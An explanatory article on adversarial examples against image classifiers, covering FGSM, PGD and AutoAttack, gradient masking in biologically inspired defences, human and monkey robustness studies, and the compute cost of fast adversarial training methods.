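# Can Biologically Inspired Learning Rules Replace Adversarial Training as a Cheap Source of Robustness?

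## Adversarial attacks, learning rules and robustness that is only apparent

An image classifier is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that takes an image's pixels and returns a label such as "cat" or "truck". In 2013 researchers discovered that small, deliberately chosen changes to the pixels can make such a network return a wrong label, often with great confidence, while a person notices nothing important. An image changed this way is an adversarial example. The standard remedy, adversarial training, generates such examples throughout training and teaches the network to label them correctly. It helps, but it multiplies the computation needed for training.

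Some researchers have looked to the brain for a source of robustness that takes less computation than adversarial training. Neural networks learn by backpropagation, which brains probably cannot carry out exactly, and people do not seem to be fooled by adversarial examples. A network that learned by a rule closer to the brain's might therefore resist attacks without being trained on adversarial examples. This is hard to establish because an attack can fail for reasons unrelated to robustness.

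### How the attacks work

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an adversarial example as an image x′ that is close to an original image x under some measure of distance but that the classifier mislabels. The usual measure is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the perturbation budget, ε, is the limit on that change. Digital images store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers rescale to run from 0 to 1. A budget of ε = 8/255, about 0.031, therefore lets the attacker change every value by up to eight levels. A red value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128, and a red value of 3 anything from 0 to 11, because values cannot go below 0. Each image in CIFAR-10, a widely used set of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so the attacker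 can adjust 3,072 numbers.

How demanding a budget is depends on the dataset. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in greyscale, researchers commonly allow 0.25 or 0.3. The pixels are almost all either ink or no ink, and people can easily read digits altered by that much, as Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) point out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. A result at 0.25 on MNIST is therefore no stronger than one at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, and probably much weaker. On either dataset, a classifier's clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images it labels correctly, and its robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly under a stated attack and budget.

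Goodfellow and colleagues also explain why such small changes are enough. Suppose a neuron computes a weighted sum of n inputs. An attacker raises each input with a positive weight by ε and lowers each input with a negative weight by the same amount. The sum then grows by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of the weights. With 3,072 inputs, an average weight size of 0.01 and ε = 8/255, each change adds only about 0.0003 on average, but together they raise the sum by almost 1. Random noise of the same size has very little effect because its contributions mostly cancel.

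In a network with many layers, the gradient of the loss takes the place of the weights. The loss L measures how wrong the network's answer is, and its gradient with respect to the input, ∇ₓL, gives for each pixel value the direction in which a small change makes the answer worse. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes one step of full size in that direction:

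x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Here θ is the network's weights and y is the correct label. The sign function returns +1 where the gradient is positive, −1 where it is negative, and 0 where it is exactly zero. At ε = 0.25, this single step raised one MNIST network's error rate to 89.4%.

A gradient describes the loss only in the immediate neighbourhood of a point, so one large step can overshoot. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the attack that Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient at each:

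xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)))

The step size α is usually a fraction of ε. The projection Π moves any value outside the budget back to its edge. Attackers commonly run the attack from several random points within the budget, and the network counts as robust on an image only if every run fails.

Both methods are white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows the model's architecture and weights. A black-box attacker either works only from the model's outputs or makes adversarial examples on a different model and tries them on the target. The second tactic, called a transfer attack, often works because networks with different designs and training data tend to misclassify the same altered images.

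PGD can fail against a network that is not robust at all. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found two common causes, the fixed step size and the usual loss function, cross-entropy. When the network puts nearly all its probability on the correct class, cross-entropy becomes so flat that the computer rounds its gradient to zero. They divided the output scores of one published CIFAR-10 model by a constant, which left all its decisions unchanged but gave PGD a usable gradient, and the measured robust accuracy was much lower.

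Their answer was AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one of them using a loss that does not depend on the scale of the model's scores. FAB, another white-box attack, searches for the smallest change that crosses a decision boundary. Square Attack uses only the model's outputs, not its gradients, and makes up to 5,000 queries. None of the attacks needs tuning, which removes one way of producing a weak attack by accident. Croce and Hein ran the set on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases they measured a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models the gap was more than 10%. They offer AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences and do not claim that passing it proves a defence is robust.

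### Backpropagation and weight transport

A learning rule is the formula by which a network's weights change after it has processed some data. Backpropagation supplies the standard rule with exact gradients, and a network with one hidden layer is enough to show how. The input x passes through a matrix of weights W₁ and a nonlinear function φ, which gives the hidden activities h = φ(W₁x). A second matrix W₂ turns these into one score per class, and the scores become probabilities p. The error at the output is e = p − y, where y has a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. With learning rate η, the output weights change by

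ΔW₂ = −η · e hᵀ

This step is local. Each weight changes in proportion to the activity on one side of the connection and the error on the other.

The hidden weights are harder, because nobody has specified what a hidden neuron should have done. Backpropagation works out each hidden neuron's share of the blame by sending the error backwards through the same weights that carried the signal forwards:

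δ = (W₂ᵀe) ⊙ φ′(W₁x)  and  ΔW₁ = −η · δxᵀ

The symbol ⊙ means element-by-element multiplication, and W₂ᵀ is the transpose of W₂, with rows and columns exchanged. Suppose a hidden neuron feeds two output neurons through weights of 0.8 and −0.3, and the errors there are 0.5 and −0.5. Its share of the error, before multiplying by φ′, is 0.8 × 0.5 + (−0.3) × (−0.5) = 0.55. A positive share means that more activity in this neuron would make the answer worse, so the rule adjusts its incoming weights to reduce that activity.

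To compute the 0.55, the feedback path needs the values 0.8 and −0.3, which are stored in the forward connections. A computer can read them from memory, but a synapse carries signals only one way, so a brain using this procedure would need a second set of synapses to bring the error back. Each would have to match the strength of a particular forward synapse elsewhere, and the two would have to stay equal while learning changed them. No known mechanism copies synaptic strengths that precisely. Neuroscientists have raised this objection to backpropagation, called the weight transport problem, since the 1980s. They also object that the procedure needs error signals that can be positive or negative, and a separate backward phase during which the forward activities stay available. Neither has an obvious counterpart in cortical neurons. A biologically inspired learning rule drops one or more of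 these features, most often the exact transposed weights.

The attacker's gradient comes from carrying the same chain of calculations one layer further, to the input, which gives ∇ₓL = W₁ᵀδ. Anyone who has the forward weights of a differentiable network can therefore compute this gradient exactly, no matter how the network was trained, even if its learning rule never used transposed weights.

### Rule, architecture and objective

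Papers on robustness often don't distinguish between kinds of biological inspiration. A designer can draw on biology for the learning rule, the architecture (which units exist, how they connect and what each computes) or the training objective (the quantity that training is meant to minimize).

Dapello, Marques and colleagues (2020), in *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs*, changed the architecture by placing a fixed block of filters, modelled on the first visual area of the primate cortex, in front of an ordinary convolutional network. Any resulting robustness has no bearing on how brains learn. Adversarial training keeps the architecture and learning rule but changes the objective to include the loss on altered images as well. A fair test of a learning rule would compare the same network, on the same objective, under backpropagation and under the alternative rule.

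The learning rule may not matter much in such a test. Goodfellow and colleagues observe that ordinary supervised training does not require the learned function to resist adversarial examples, and that the training procedure has to encode this requirement somehow. A new rule applied to the same objective does not encode it explicitly, but could still affect robustness. Many different settings of the weights fit the training images about equally well, and some make the network less sensitive to small changes in the input. Two rules may settle on different settings. This is the most plausible way a learning rule could provide robustness without adversarial training, but whether any rule does so is an empirical question.

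### The argument from brains

The case for trying biological learning rules rests on the fact that people correctly classify images despite perturbations that cause networks to misclassify them. Brains do not learn by backpropagation, so something in the way they learn may confer this resistance, and a network trained in a similar way may share it. Nayebi and Ganguli (2017), in *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, made an early argument of this kind, though they based it on how single neurons work rather than on how brains learn. They held that vulnerable networks lack "a fundamental ingredient that is implemented in the brain", and they doubted that neural circuits find adversarial examples against themselves and train on them.

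The premise that people are robust to adversarial perturbations is less certain than it seems. Nobody can run PGD on a person, because nobody has a person's weights. We know only that perturbations computed on networks rarely fool people, and a failed transfer attack is the weakest kind of evidence for robustness.

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tried to make the transfer succeed. They computed perturbations against ten networks at once, each with an added first layer that blurred the image towards its edges, as the eye does. They showed the resulting images to 38 people for about 63 milliseconds, followed by random patterns to cut off further processing. Participants had to choose between two classes, such as cat and dog. In one condition neither option was correct, as when a participant saw an aeroplane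 perturbed towards "dog". Participants in this condition chose the targeted class more often than chance in all three groups of classes. When a correct answer was available, they made more mistakes on adversarial images than on clean ones. In the cat-and-dog group this held for 29 of 35 participants.

A perturbation could lower accuracy simply by degrading the image. To control for this, Elsayed and colleagues flipped the same perturbation upside down before adding it, which keeps its statistics but removes its fit to the image. Adversarial images also caused more errors than these controls, clearly for pets and vegetables and marginally for spiders and snakes.

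However, the perturbation budget was large, at 32 levels out of 255. That is four times the common 8/255, and the changes were visible on the screen. People without a time limit generally still saw the right class. Elsayed and colleagues offer two possible explanations. Unhurried people may be truly more robust, because feedback and sideways connections in the cortex have time to act. Or they may be just as vulnerable, but to perturbations that can't be found using a purely feedforward network. The experiment does not show which explanation is right, and both concern the brain's wiring rather than its learning rule.

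In *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) attacked neurons directly instead of testing behaviour. They recorded from 21 sites in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the pathway that recognises objects, and fitted a network to predict the responses. They ran PGD on that network to find perturbations that should change a given site's response as much as possible, showed the perturbed images to the monkey, and used the new recordings to improve the network for the next day. The attacks grew steadily stronger over six days. They then calculated each site's sensitivity as the average change in response that a perturbation of a given size could produce, divided by the standard deviation of the site's responses to ordinary images. Dividing by the standard deviation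 puts spikes per second and the activity of artificial units on the same scale.

Guo and colleagues measured the size of a perturbation by its L2 norm, the square root of the summed squares of all pixel changes, rather than by a per-pixel limit. Turning one black pixel white has size 1.73 on this scale, and the perturbations of Elsayed and colleagues come to about 49. Guo and colleagues used sizes between 1 and 10. Human observers asked whether two images were identical detected a perturbation of size 1 in 51% of trials, where guessing gives 50%, yet the neurons already responded to it. At just over 2.5, a site that did not normally respond to dogs could respond to a dog as strongly as to its preferred category. At 10, the average response rose to 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for the preferred categories.

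The neural sites were about ten times less sensitive than units in a standard ResNet50, which agrees with the common belief that biological vision is more robust. But units in two adversarially trained networks were slightly less sensitive than the neurons. The attack on the monkey also relied on an imperfect model, so the neurons' true sensitivity can only be higher than measured.

This does not show that monkeys misclassify the images. A decision draws on many neurons, and Guo and colleagues suggest that the population, or a later brain area, may correct the errors of single sites. They also leave open that primate recognition is less robust than everyone assumes; by one estimate, people also misread some of the attacked CIFAR-10 images that defeat the best classifiers. The sample is also small, at 21 sites in one animal. Still, single sites are the only level at which anyone has attacked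 the visual brain in a roughly white-box way, and the results there do not show that it is more robust than adversarially trained networks.

Robustness also does not seem to require categorising images as people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) generated 1,008 images on which pairs of fairly robust, adversarially trained classifiers confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. On the images generated from its disagreements with other classifiers, each classifier predicted individual answers at chance, between 48.6% and 51.3%. The majority view of the other participants predicted them with 85.0% to 86.8% accuracy.

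The premise about backpropagation is better supported, at least for the exact procedure, though brains may approximate it. Elsayed and colleagues note that the visual cortex has many times more feedback than feedforward connections, so some kind of return path exists, even if its connection strengths do not match those of the forward path.

The largest gap in the argument is the step from the two premises to the learning rule. Brains differ from image classifiers in many ways besides how they learn. The eye resolves fine detail only near the centre of gaze, so the retina filters out perturbations that depend on sharp vision at the edge of the picture. The eye is also sensitive to change over time, and it moves, so the brain receives a series of glimpses rather than the single static grid a classifier gets. The cortex also has extensive recurrent activity, which most classifiers lack. Any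 of these differences could explain whatever robustness people have, and all of them concern the architecture or the input rather than the learning rule.

There is also direct evidence that backpropagation through hidden layers is not what makes classifiers vulnerable. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a logistic regression model that told 3s from 7s on MNIST. The model has a single layer of weights and no hidden neurons, so it needs no transposed feedback to learn. Its error rate rose from 1.6% on clean digits to 99% under FGSM at ε = 0.25. Elsayed and colleagues, summarising earlier work, add that adversarial examples made for a neural network can fool a decision tree, which learns by an entirely different algorithm. A biologically inspired rule could still happen to produce robust networks, but these results remove most of the reason to expect that just because brains avoid backpropagation.

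### When the attack fails and the network is not robust

A network trained by a new rule may keep its accuracy under FGSM or PGD because few adversarial examples exist within the budget, or because many exist and the attack missed them. In the second case, called gradient masking, the gradients give the attack no useful direction. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a leading 2018 conference. Their creators had argued for white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven of the defences relied on gradient masking, and new attacks broke six of those completely and the seventh partly.

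Gradients can become useless in several ways. An operation that has no derivative or is numerically unstable yields a missing or wrong gradient. Randomness inside the network makes each gradient a noisy sample. Very long chains of computation can make gradients vanish or explode.

Athalye and colleagues list behaviours that should arouse suspicion because a competent attack would not produce them. An iterative attack should beat a one-step attack, since it can do everything the one-step attack does and then continue. A white-box attack should beat a black-box attack, since it has strictly more information. Success should grow with ε and reach 100% when ε is unlimited, because the attack can then turn any image into uniform grey or a picture of something else. Random sampling within the ε budget should not find adversarial examples where a gradient search has found none.

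In *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, Gomes (2022) ran such checks on a range of CIFAR-10 networks. Some of the results, given as the percentage of images classified correctly at ε = 8/255, show what masking looks like. SPSA is a black-box attack that estimates gradients from the model's outputs.

| Network in Gomes's tests | Clean | FGSM | PGD | SPSA | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
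| Ordinary training | 93.0 | 28.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial training with PGD, ε = 8/255 | 66.0 | 35.0 | 29.5 | 39.0 | 27.5 |
| Adversarial training with FGSM, ε = 16/255 | 71.0 | 77.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Ordinary training with clipped weight updates | 93.0 | 54.0 | 11.5 | 41.0 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial Interpolation (a published defence) | 91.5 | 76.0 | 73.5 | 73.0 | 39.0 |

In the second row, accuracy is fairly similar across the attacks, as it should be for a network with real but limited robustness. The network in the third row was more accurate under FGSM than on clean images, and its accuracy rose further, to 88.5%, when the budget doubled, but PGD reduced it to zero. Gomes plotted the loss along the gradient for networks of this type and found that it rises sharply close to the image and then falls rapidly, so a single long step lands beyond the peak. The last row is the most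 instructive for anyone who relies on PGD alone, because accuracy was 73.5% under PGD but only 39% under AutoAttack. Even with an unlimited budget, PGD left 4% of images correctly classified, which was a sign that its result was unreliable.

The clipped network differs from the ordinary one only in that training limits the size of its weight updates. This alone raised accuracy under FGSM from 28% to 54%, but tests with AutoAttack revealed no robustness behind the gain. Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger (2021), in *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, report something similar for training that clips the updates and adds noise to them to protect the privacy of the training data. With certain settings, PGD on MNIST stopped making progress after about ten steps and never reached full success. Earlier researchers had taken this for a gain in robustness,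 but Boenisch and colleagues attribute it to masking. Masking can evidently arise unintentionally from changes to how weights are updated. Neither of these changes is biological, but a biologically inspired rule alters the updates far more drastically.

The checklist can expose a false claim of robustness, but passing it does not show that a network is robust. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, studied a defence that adds learned amounts of random noise inside the network and had passed all five checks. On 100 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, one version raised accuracy under PGD from 50.9% to 60.6% at ε = 4/255. When the researchers averaged the gradient over 25 samples of the noise at each step, accuracy fell to 44.5%, below that of the same network without the noise. Athalye and colleagues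 had warned that their list might not catch every case. Establishing robustness requires attacks adapted to the particular network.

### The saturated networks of Nayebi and Ganguli

Nayebi and Ganguli proposed an early biologically inspired defence whose robustness soon proved to be only apparent. They started from dendrites, the branching fibres through which a neuron receives its input. Because of active processes in the dendrites, a neuron can simply add together only about ten to a hundred inputs, and many parts of the dendritic tree behave like switches that are either fully on or fully off. If adversarial examples come from adding up thousands of tiny changes, as Goodfellow and colleagues argued, such switches should block them. Nayebi and Ganguli imitated the switches without modelling dendrites, by adding a penalty to the loss that pushed every unit towards the flat, saturated part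 of its response curve, where small changes in input leave the output the same. They trained with Adam, a common optimiser that relies on backpropagation, so the biology influenced the objective but not the learning rule.

On MNIST, under FGSM at ε = 0.25, a fully connected network with sigmoid units, whose outputs run smoothly from 0 to 1, had 0% accuracy with ordinary training, 81.71% with adversarial training and 94.43% with the penalty. A convolutional network scored 83.83% with adversarial training and 98.45% with the penalty, which barely reduced its clean accuracy. Iterative attacks also did poorly. In some cases, such as turning a 3 into a 7, the attack had not succeeded after 30 million steps, apparently with no cap on the size of the change. Nayebi and Ganguli took this as further evidence of robustness. By the criteria that Athalye and colleagues published a year later, it is a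 warning sign, because an attack that may change the image without limit can always turn a 3 into a 7.

Brendel and Bethge (2017) replied within weeks in *Comment on Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*. They trained saturated networks and found that more than 98% of the gradient entries were exactly zero, and the rest were sixteen orders of magnitude smaller than in an ordinary network. The slope of a sigmoid unit is σ(1 − σ), where σ is its output. When the unit is strongly driven, the computer rounds σ to exactly 1, which makes the slope exactly 0. The whole gradient was zero for 97.9% of the images. FGSM uses only the gradient's sign, so it left these images unchanged, and classifying them correctly was counted as resisting the attack.

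Brendel and Bethge corrected the attack by computing the gradient on a copy of the network whose sigmoids had lower gain. Lowering the gain makes the sigmoids' response less steep but hardly alters the activities in a saturated network. The two researchers then tested the resulting images on the original network. Its accuracy, which was 97.2% on clean digits and 96.6% under plain FGSM, dropped to 1.7%. The accuracy of a second network, with rectified linear units, fell from 98.0% to 8.4% under a similarly corrected attack.

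Brendel and Bethge did not have the original code and could not rule out that their networks differed from Nayebi and Ganguli's in some way that mattered. They concluded only that no one had yet shown the robustness to be more than a numerical accident. In their comment, they tested fully connected networks but not the convolutional network that had scored 98.45%.

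## Adversarial training: what it costs and what it achieves

Adversarial training is one of the few defences that withstood the attacks of Athalye and colleagues in 2018, and most of the progress since then builds on it. A biologically inspired learning rule therefore has to compete with adversarial training on how much robustness it provides for the compute it uses. Standard adversarial training needs a lot of compute, but researchers have found ways to cut most of it.

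### The objective and one training step

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss on the training images small. Madry and colleagues changed the objective, so that the weights must make the loss small on the worst image an attacker could produce within the budget:

min over θ of E [ max over |δ| ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

E is the average over training images x with labels y, and δ is the perturbation. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem and the outer minimum is the trainer's. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so training approximates the solution with PGD.

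In each iteration, the program takes a small batch of training images and attacks each one with PGD, typically for ten steps, while the weights stay fixed. Each step takes one forward pass through the network and one backward pass to the pixels. The program then runs the network on the finished adversarial images, computes the gradient for the weights and updates them. By the time the same images come up again, the network has changed and the old perturbations are out of date, so the program has to compute new ones, which is why adversarial training takes so much computation.

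Many recent models use a variant called TRADES, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019. Its loss has two parts:

L(θ, x, y) + β · KL( p(x) ‖ p(x + δ) )

Here p(x) is the set of class probabilities for the clean image, and p(x + δ) is the set for the perturbed one. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much they differ. The first part rewards correct answers on clean images, the second rewards answers that do not change under attack, and β sets the balance between them.

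### Counting the cost

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured the compute for one training iteration in forward passes, single runs of the network from image to answer. A normal backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, because each layer must compute one gradient for its own weights and another to pass to the layer below. An ordinary iteration therefore takes about as much compute as three forward passes.

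An attack step needs no gradients for the weights, so its backward pass takes only about 1 unit of compute, the same as a forward pass, and the whole step takes 2. Ten steps take 20. The TRADES attack also needs the network's output on the clean image, which adds 1. Computing the loss takes two more forward passes, one on the clean images and one on the attacked ones. The final backward pass covers both sets and adds 4. The total is 27, or nine times the compute of an ordinary training step. Bartoldson and colleagues got the same figure by counting arithmetic operations with software. They note that reusing the clean output could save one pass.

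Without TRADES, the same way of counting gives 2K + 3 forward passes for K attack steps. With seven steps that is 17, or 5.7 times the computation of ordinary training. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) uses a simpler rule, K + 1 times, which gives 8. The paper lists training times of 5,418 minutes with seven PGD steps and 780 minutes for ordinary training, a ratio of 6.9, which falls between the two estimates.

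All of this extra computation happens during training. Adversarial training changes the values of the weights and adds nothing to the network, so a trained model takes exactly as long to classify an image as an ordinary model of the same design. However, adversarial training favors larger networks, which gain more robustness but take longer to train and run. When Shafahi and colleagues replaced a 50-layer network with a 152-layer one on ImageNet, accuracy under PGD rose by about four points, and training took 2.4 times as long.

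### How far more computation can go

Adversarial training requires extra computation at each iteration, and the most robust models also train on far more images than the 50,000 in CIFAR-10's training set. Bartoldson and colleagues studied how robustness depends on the size of the network, the number of training images and the quality of those images, most of which came from image generators. They trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million weights, on between 5 million and 100 million synthetic images. They used seven generator settings to vary image quality, which they measured by how closely the statistics of the synthetic images matched those of real ones. In these experiments, a network saw nearly every image only once. The whole project took 238 training runs and more than 10²² arithmetic operations.

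To the results they fitted scaling laws, formulas that predict the loss from the resources spent. The main one has the form

L = A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ + E

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants estimated from the runs. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the dataset grows. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. Poor synthetic images raise E, and they also change B. The fitted formula predicted the losses on two synthetic datasets that had played no part in the fitting, and two alternative formulas led to similar conclusions.

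The laws implied that the previous best model was too large for its training budget. A network with 79 million weights instead of 267 million, trained on more images with the same amount of computation, scored about one point higher. With a larger budget, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network on 300 million different synthetic images, mixed with real ones and partly repeated to give 500 million samples. The training took over 10²¹ operations. The network classified 93.68% of clean CIFAR-10 test images correctly and 73.71% under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255.

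The same laws predict that much more computation would add little robustness. Even with unlimited perfect synthetic images, robust accuracy would level off near 90%. Reaching that region, where the researchers also place human performance, would take roughly 10³⁰ operations, or by their estimate about 3,000 years on 25,000 of 2024's leading graphics processors. This figure extrapolates nine orders of magnitude beyond the largest run and assumes the same kind of network and training method, so it is too uncertain to serve as a forecast. But it reasonably supports the view that progress has to come from better methods, which advocates of biological learning rules hope to provide.

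### The images that people also misread

A ceiling of 90% could mean that the formula is wrong, or that about a tenth of the attacked test images cannot be classified correctly. Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 test images, out of 10,000, that their best model got wrong under AutoAttack. Three people and GPT-4 classified the attacked versions and rated their confidence as high or low. The three people later classified the clean versions, and their accuracy was on average 25% lower on the attacked images.

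Humans classified about 64% of the attacked images correctly. If we assume they would also have correctly classified all 7,371 images that the network got right, their average accuracy on the full set is 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. GPT-4 reaches 85.31% on the same assumption.

The researchers called an image valid if at least two of the four classifiers named the original class, or if one person did so with high confidence. Of the 2,629 images, 727 were invalid. Some no longer showed any clear object. In 39% of the invalid images, the attack had produced what looked like an object of another class, and most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network. Removing the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%.

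All three participants belonged to the research team, which is a weak basis for a figure as precise as 90.46%. The perturbations were also designed to fool the network, and people might do worse against perturbations designed for them. The individual images are stronger evidence than the average, because an image of a horse that several people see as something else is a poor test of whether a classifier recognises horses.

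The result also matters for the argument from brains. In the experiment of Elsayed and colleagues, people with enough time generally still saw the right class. Here people often did not, even though they had no such short time limit and the perturbation budget was a quarter as large. The tiny images were presumably easier to spoil. The attacks also targeted a robust network, and Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work in which perturbations computed on robust networks fooled people more easily. So 100% is the wrong target for a brain-like classifier on this benchmark, and human performance may not be far above 90%.

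### The best results in 2026

RobustBench, a public leaderboard that evaluates models with AutoAttack, still ranked this 73.71% network first for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 in April 2026. The runner-up is the same network with an added operation, MeanSparse, that removes small variations in its internal features. It initially scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, but only 73.10% under an attack that used a smoother substitute for MeanSparse when computing gradients. Gradient masking can therefore inflate results even at the top of a carefully maintained leaderboard.

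Outside it, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) report a higher figure of 74.97% under AutoAttack, with 95.76% clean accuracy, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*. Their network is a vision transformer, which divides the image into patches and relates them to one another. They used ten-step TRADES training for 10,000 epochs on a TPU v4-256, a large group of Google's AI processors. If an epoch means 50,000 images, the network processed 500 million samples, as many as the network of Bartoldson and colleagues. At the speed Wu, Song and colleagues give, that would take about 43 hours.

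Synthetic data accounts for much of this progress. In a shorter experiment with a smaller transformer, Wu and colleagues varied the share of synthetic images in the training data. The network reached 77.16% clean accuracy and 56.85% accuracy under PGD when trained only on real images, and 94.40% and 73.77% when 90% of the images were synthetic. The original PGD-trained network of Madry and colleagues, which used no synthetic data, has 44.04% robust accuracy on RobustBench.

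On ImageNet, researchers usually let the attacker change each pixel value by up to 4/255 of its range. In 2024, the best leaderboard models classified just under 60% of images correctly under attack. That same year, a very large transformer adversarially trained on a web-scale collection of images beat the previous record by 11.4 points, which puts the best result at about 71%.

RobustBench also lists some defences that do not train on attacked images. One network, trained with a penalty on the curvature of its loss, kept 38.50% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, so some robustness is possible without adversarial training. Four published defences at the bottom of the list kept 1.35% or less, hardly better than the 0% of an ordinary network.

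### Recycling the gradient

Few laboratories need record robustness, so it makes more sense to compare a low-compute biological method with low-compute versions of adversarial training than with a run of 10²¹ operations.

Backpropagation can compute the attacker's gradient by going one layer past the gradients that update the weights, so Shafahi and colleagues get it from the same backward pass with almost no extra computation. Their "free" training uses each backward pass to update both the weights and the perturbation. A single update would leave the perturbation weak, so the program trains on the same batch m times in a row and then carries the perturbation over to the next batch. To keep the number of updates unchanged, it goes through the dataset 1/m as many times.

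Free adversarial training with m = 8 on CIFAR-10 took 785 minutes, compared with 780 for ordinary training and 5,418 for seven-step PGD training. The free-trained network had 46.82% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack, slightly higher than the PGD-trained network's 45.84%, and its clean accuracy was 85.96%, compared with 87.25%. Under AutoAttack, however, RobustBench lists a free-trained network at 41.47%, below the PGD-trained network's 44.04%. Free training still keeps most of the robustness of PGD training and adds almost no training time.

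Free training does less well on large images. On ImageNet, with perturbations of up to 4/255, a free-trained 50-layer network reached 31.8% accuracy under a 100-step PGD attack after about 50 hours of training on four GPUs. Training with only two PGD steps took nearly three and a half times as long and reached 36.3%.

### One step, and how it fails

Another way to reduce the compute is to use a single-step attack. Goodfellow and colleagues trained on FGSM examples from the start, which Shafahi and colleagues estimate only doubles the compute needed for training. Counted in forward passes, it takes 5, against 3 for standard training. But networks trained this way often resisted FGSM and not stronger attacks. In 2020 Wong, Rice and Kolter returned to the method and started each attack from a random point within the perturbation budget, which often prevented this problem. Their network has a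 robust accuracy of 43.21% on RobustBench, less than a percentage point below the original PGD-trained model, though their network is much smaller.

They also identified the failure, now called catastrophic overfitting. After a period of successful training, accuracy under PGD falls to nearly zero, often within a single epoch, while accuracy under FGSM rises sharply, sometimes above clean accuracy. The FGSM-trained network in Gomes's tests shows the same pattern.

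Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, attribute the collapse to the fixed length of the attack step. Every adversarial example in training lies at about the same distance from its original, so the network can lower its loss by fitting examples at that distance alone. They tested a collapsed network with FGSM steps of different lengths. Its accuracy was high at 6/255, near the training budget of 8/255, but dropped sharply at 2/255. The network had learned to classify examples at the full step length but misclassified examples closer to the original, which PGD can find.

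Most remedies interfere with this shortcut. Some add larger random noise to make the training examples more varied. Others penalise the network when its gradients differ between neighbouring points, which keeps the loss close to linear but requires extra gradient computations. Still others change the step length during training.

Teymourian and colleagues take this last approach in a method also called SORA. At each update, the program compares the gradients from before and after the attack step. If they agree, the loss is nearly straight and a long step is safe. Disagreement means that the loss curves, so the program shortens the following steps. It also draws a random step length for each pixel value. Ordinary one-step training already computes both gradients, so the check adds almost no computation. The agreement between the gradients began to fall about 50 batches before FGSM and PGD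 accuracy visibly diverged.

How much such adjustments help depends heavily on the dataset. On CIFAR-10, SORA almost always chose the longest permitted step, so it had little to correct. On PathMNIST, a collection of medical tissue images, two earlier one-step methods had only 1.90% and 1.89% accuracy under AutoAttack, while SORA had 35.54%. A method that looks stable on CIFAR-10 may therefore fail on a harder dataset. Teymourian and colleagues searched for better settings for the older methods and found none that worked on PathMNIST without a large loss elsewhere. They argue that many fast methods are less efficient than they appear because they have to be tuned again for each new dataset.

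### The cheap methods under equal conditions

Published savings in training time are hard to compare because each team chooses its own network and training schedule. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) reimplemented more than twenty methods and trained each three times on the same networks for 100 epochs, without extra data. The table gives clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack in per cent, and training time in seconds. Tiny-ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

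| Method in Pan and Yao's tests | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 AutoAttack | Time | Tiny-ImageNet AutoAttack | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 85.4 | 44.3 | 6,954 | 17.0 | 28,575 |
| PGD training with weight averaging | 82.4 | 50.5 | 7,027 | 19.8 | 28,573 |
| Free training | 75.2 | 44.3 | 1,979 | 13.5 | 8,293 |
| One step, random start | 77.7 | 43.1 | 1,902 | 16.3 | 8,129 |
| One step, larger noise (N-FGSM) | 78.6 | 47.8 | 1,941 | 18.8 | 8,163 |
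| One step, label information removed (LIET) | 80.7 | 50.0 | 2,605 | 19.9 | 11,463 |
| One step, output consistency penalty (NuAT) | 81.0 | 50.1 | 2,937 | 10.2 | 15,309 |

Weight averaging, which uses a running average of the weights from training as the final model, adds about six points to PGD training on CIFAR-10. Pan and Yao also used it for the fast methods, so the fair comparison for those is PGD with weight averaging, in the second row. LIET comes within half a point of that row on CIFAR-10 and slightly exceeds it on Tiny-ImageNet, in about 40% of the time or less. N-FGSM takes less than 30% of the time and scores one to three points lower.

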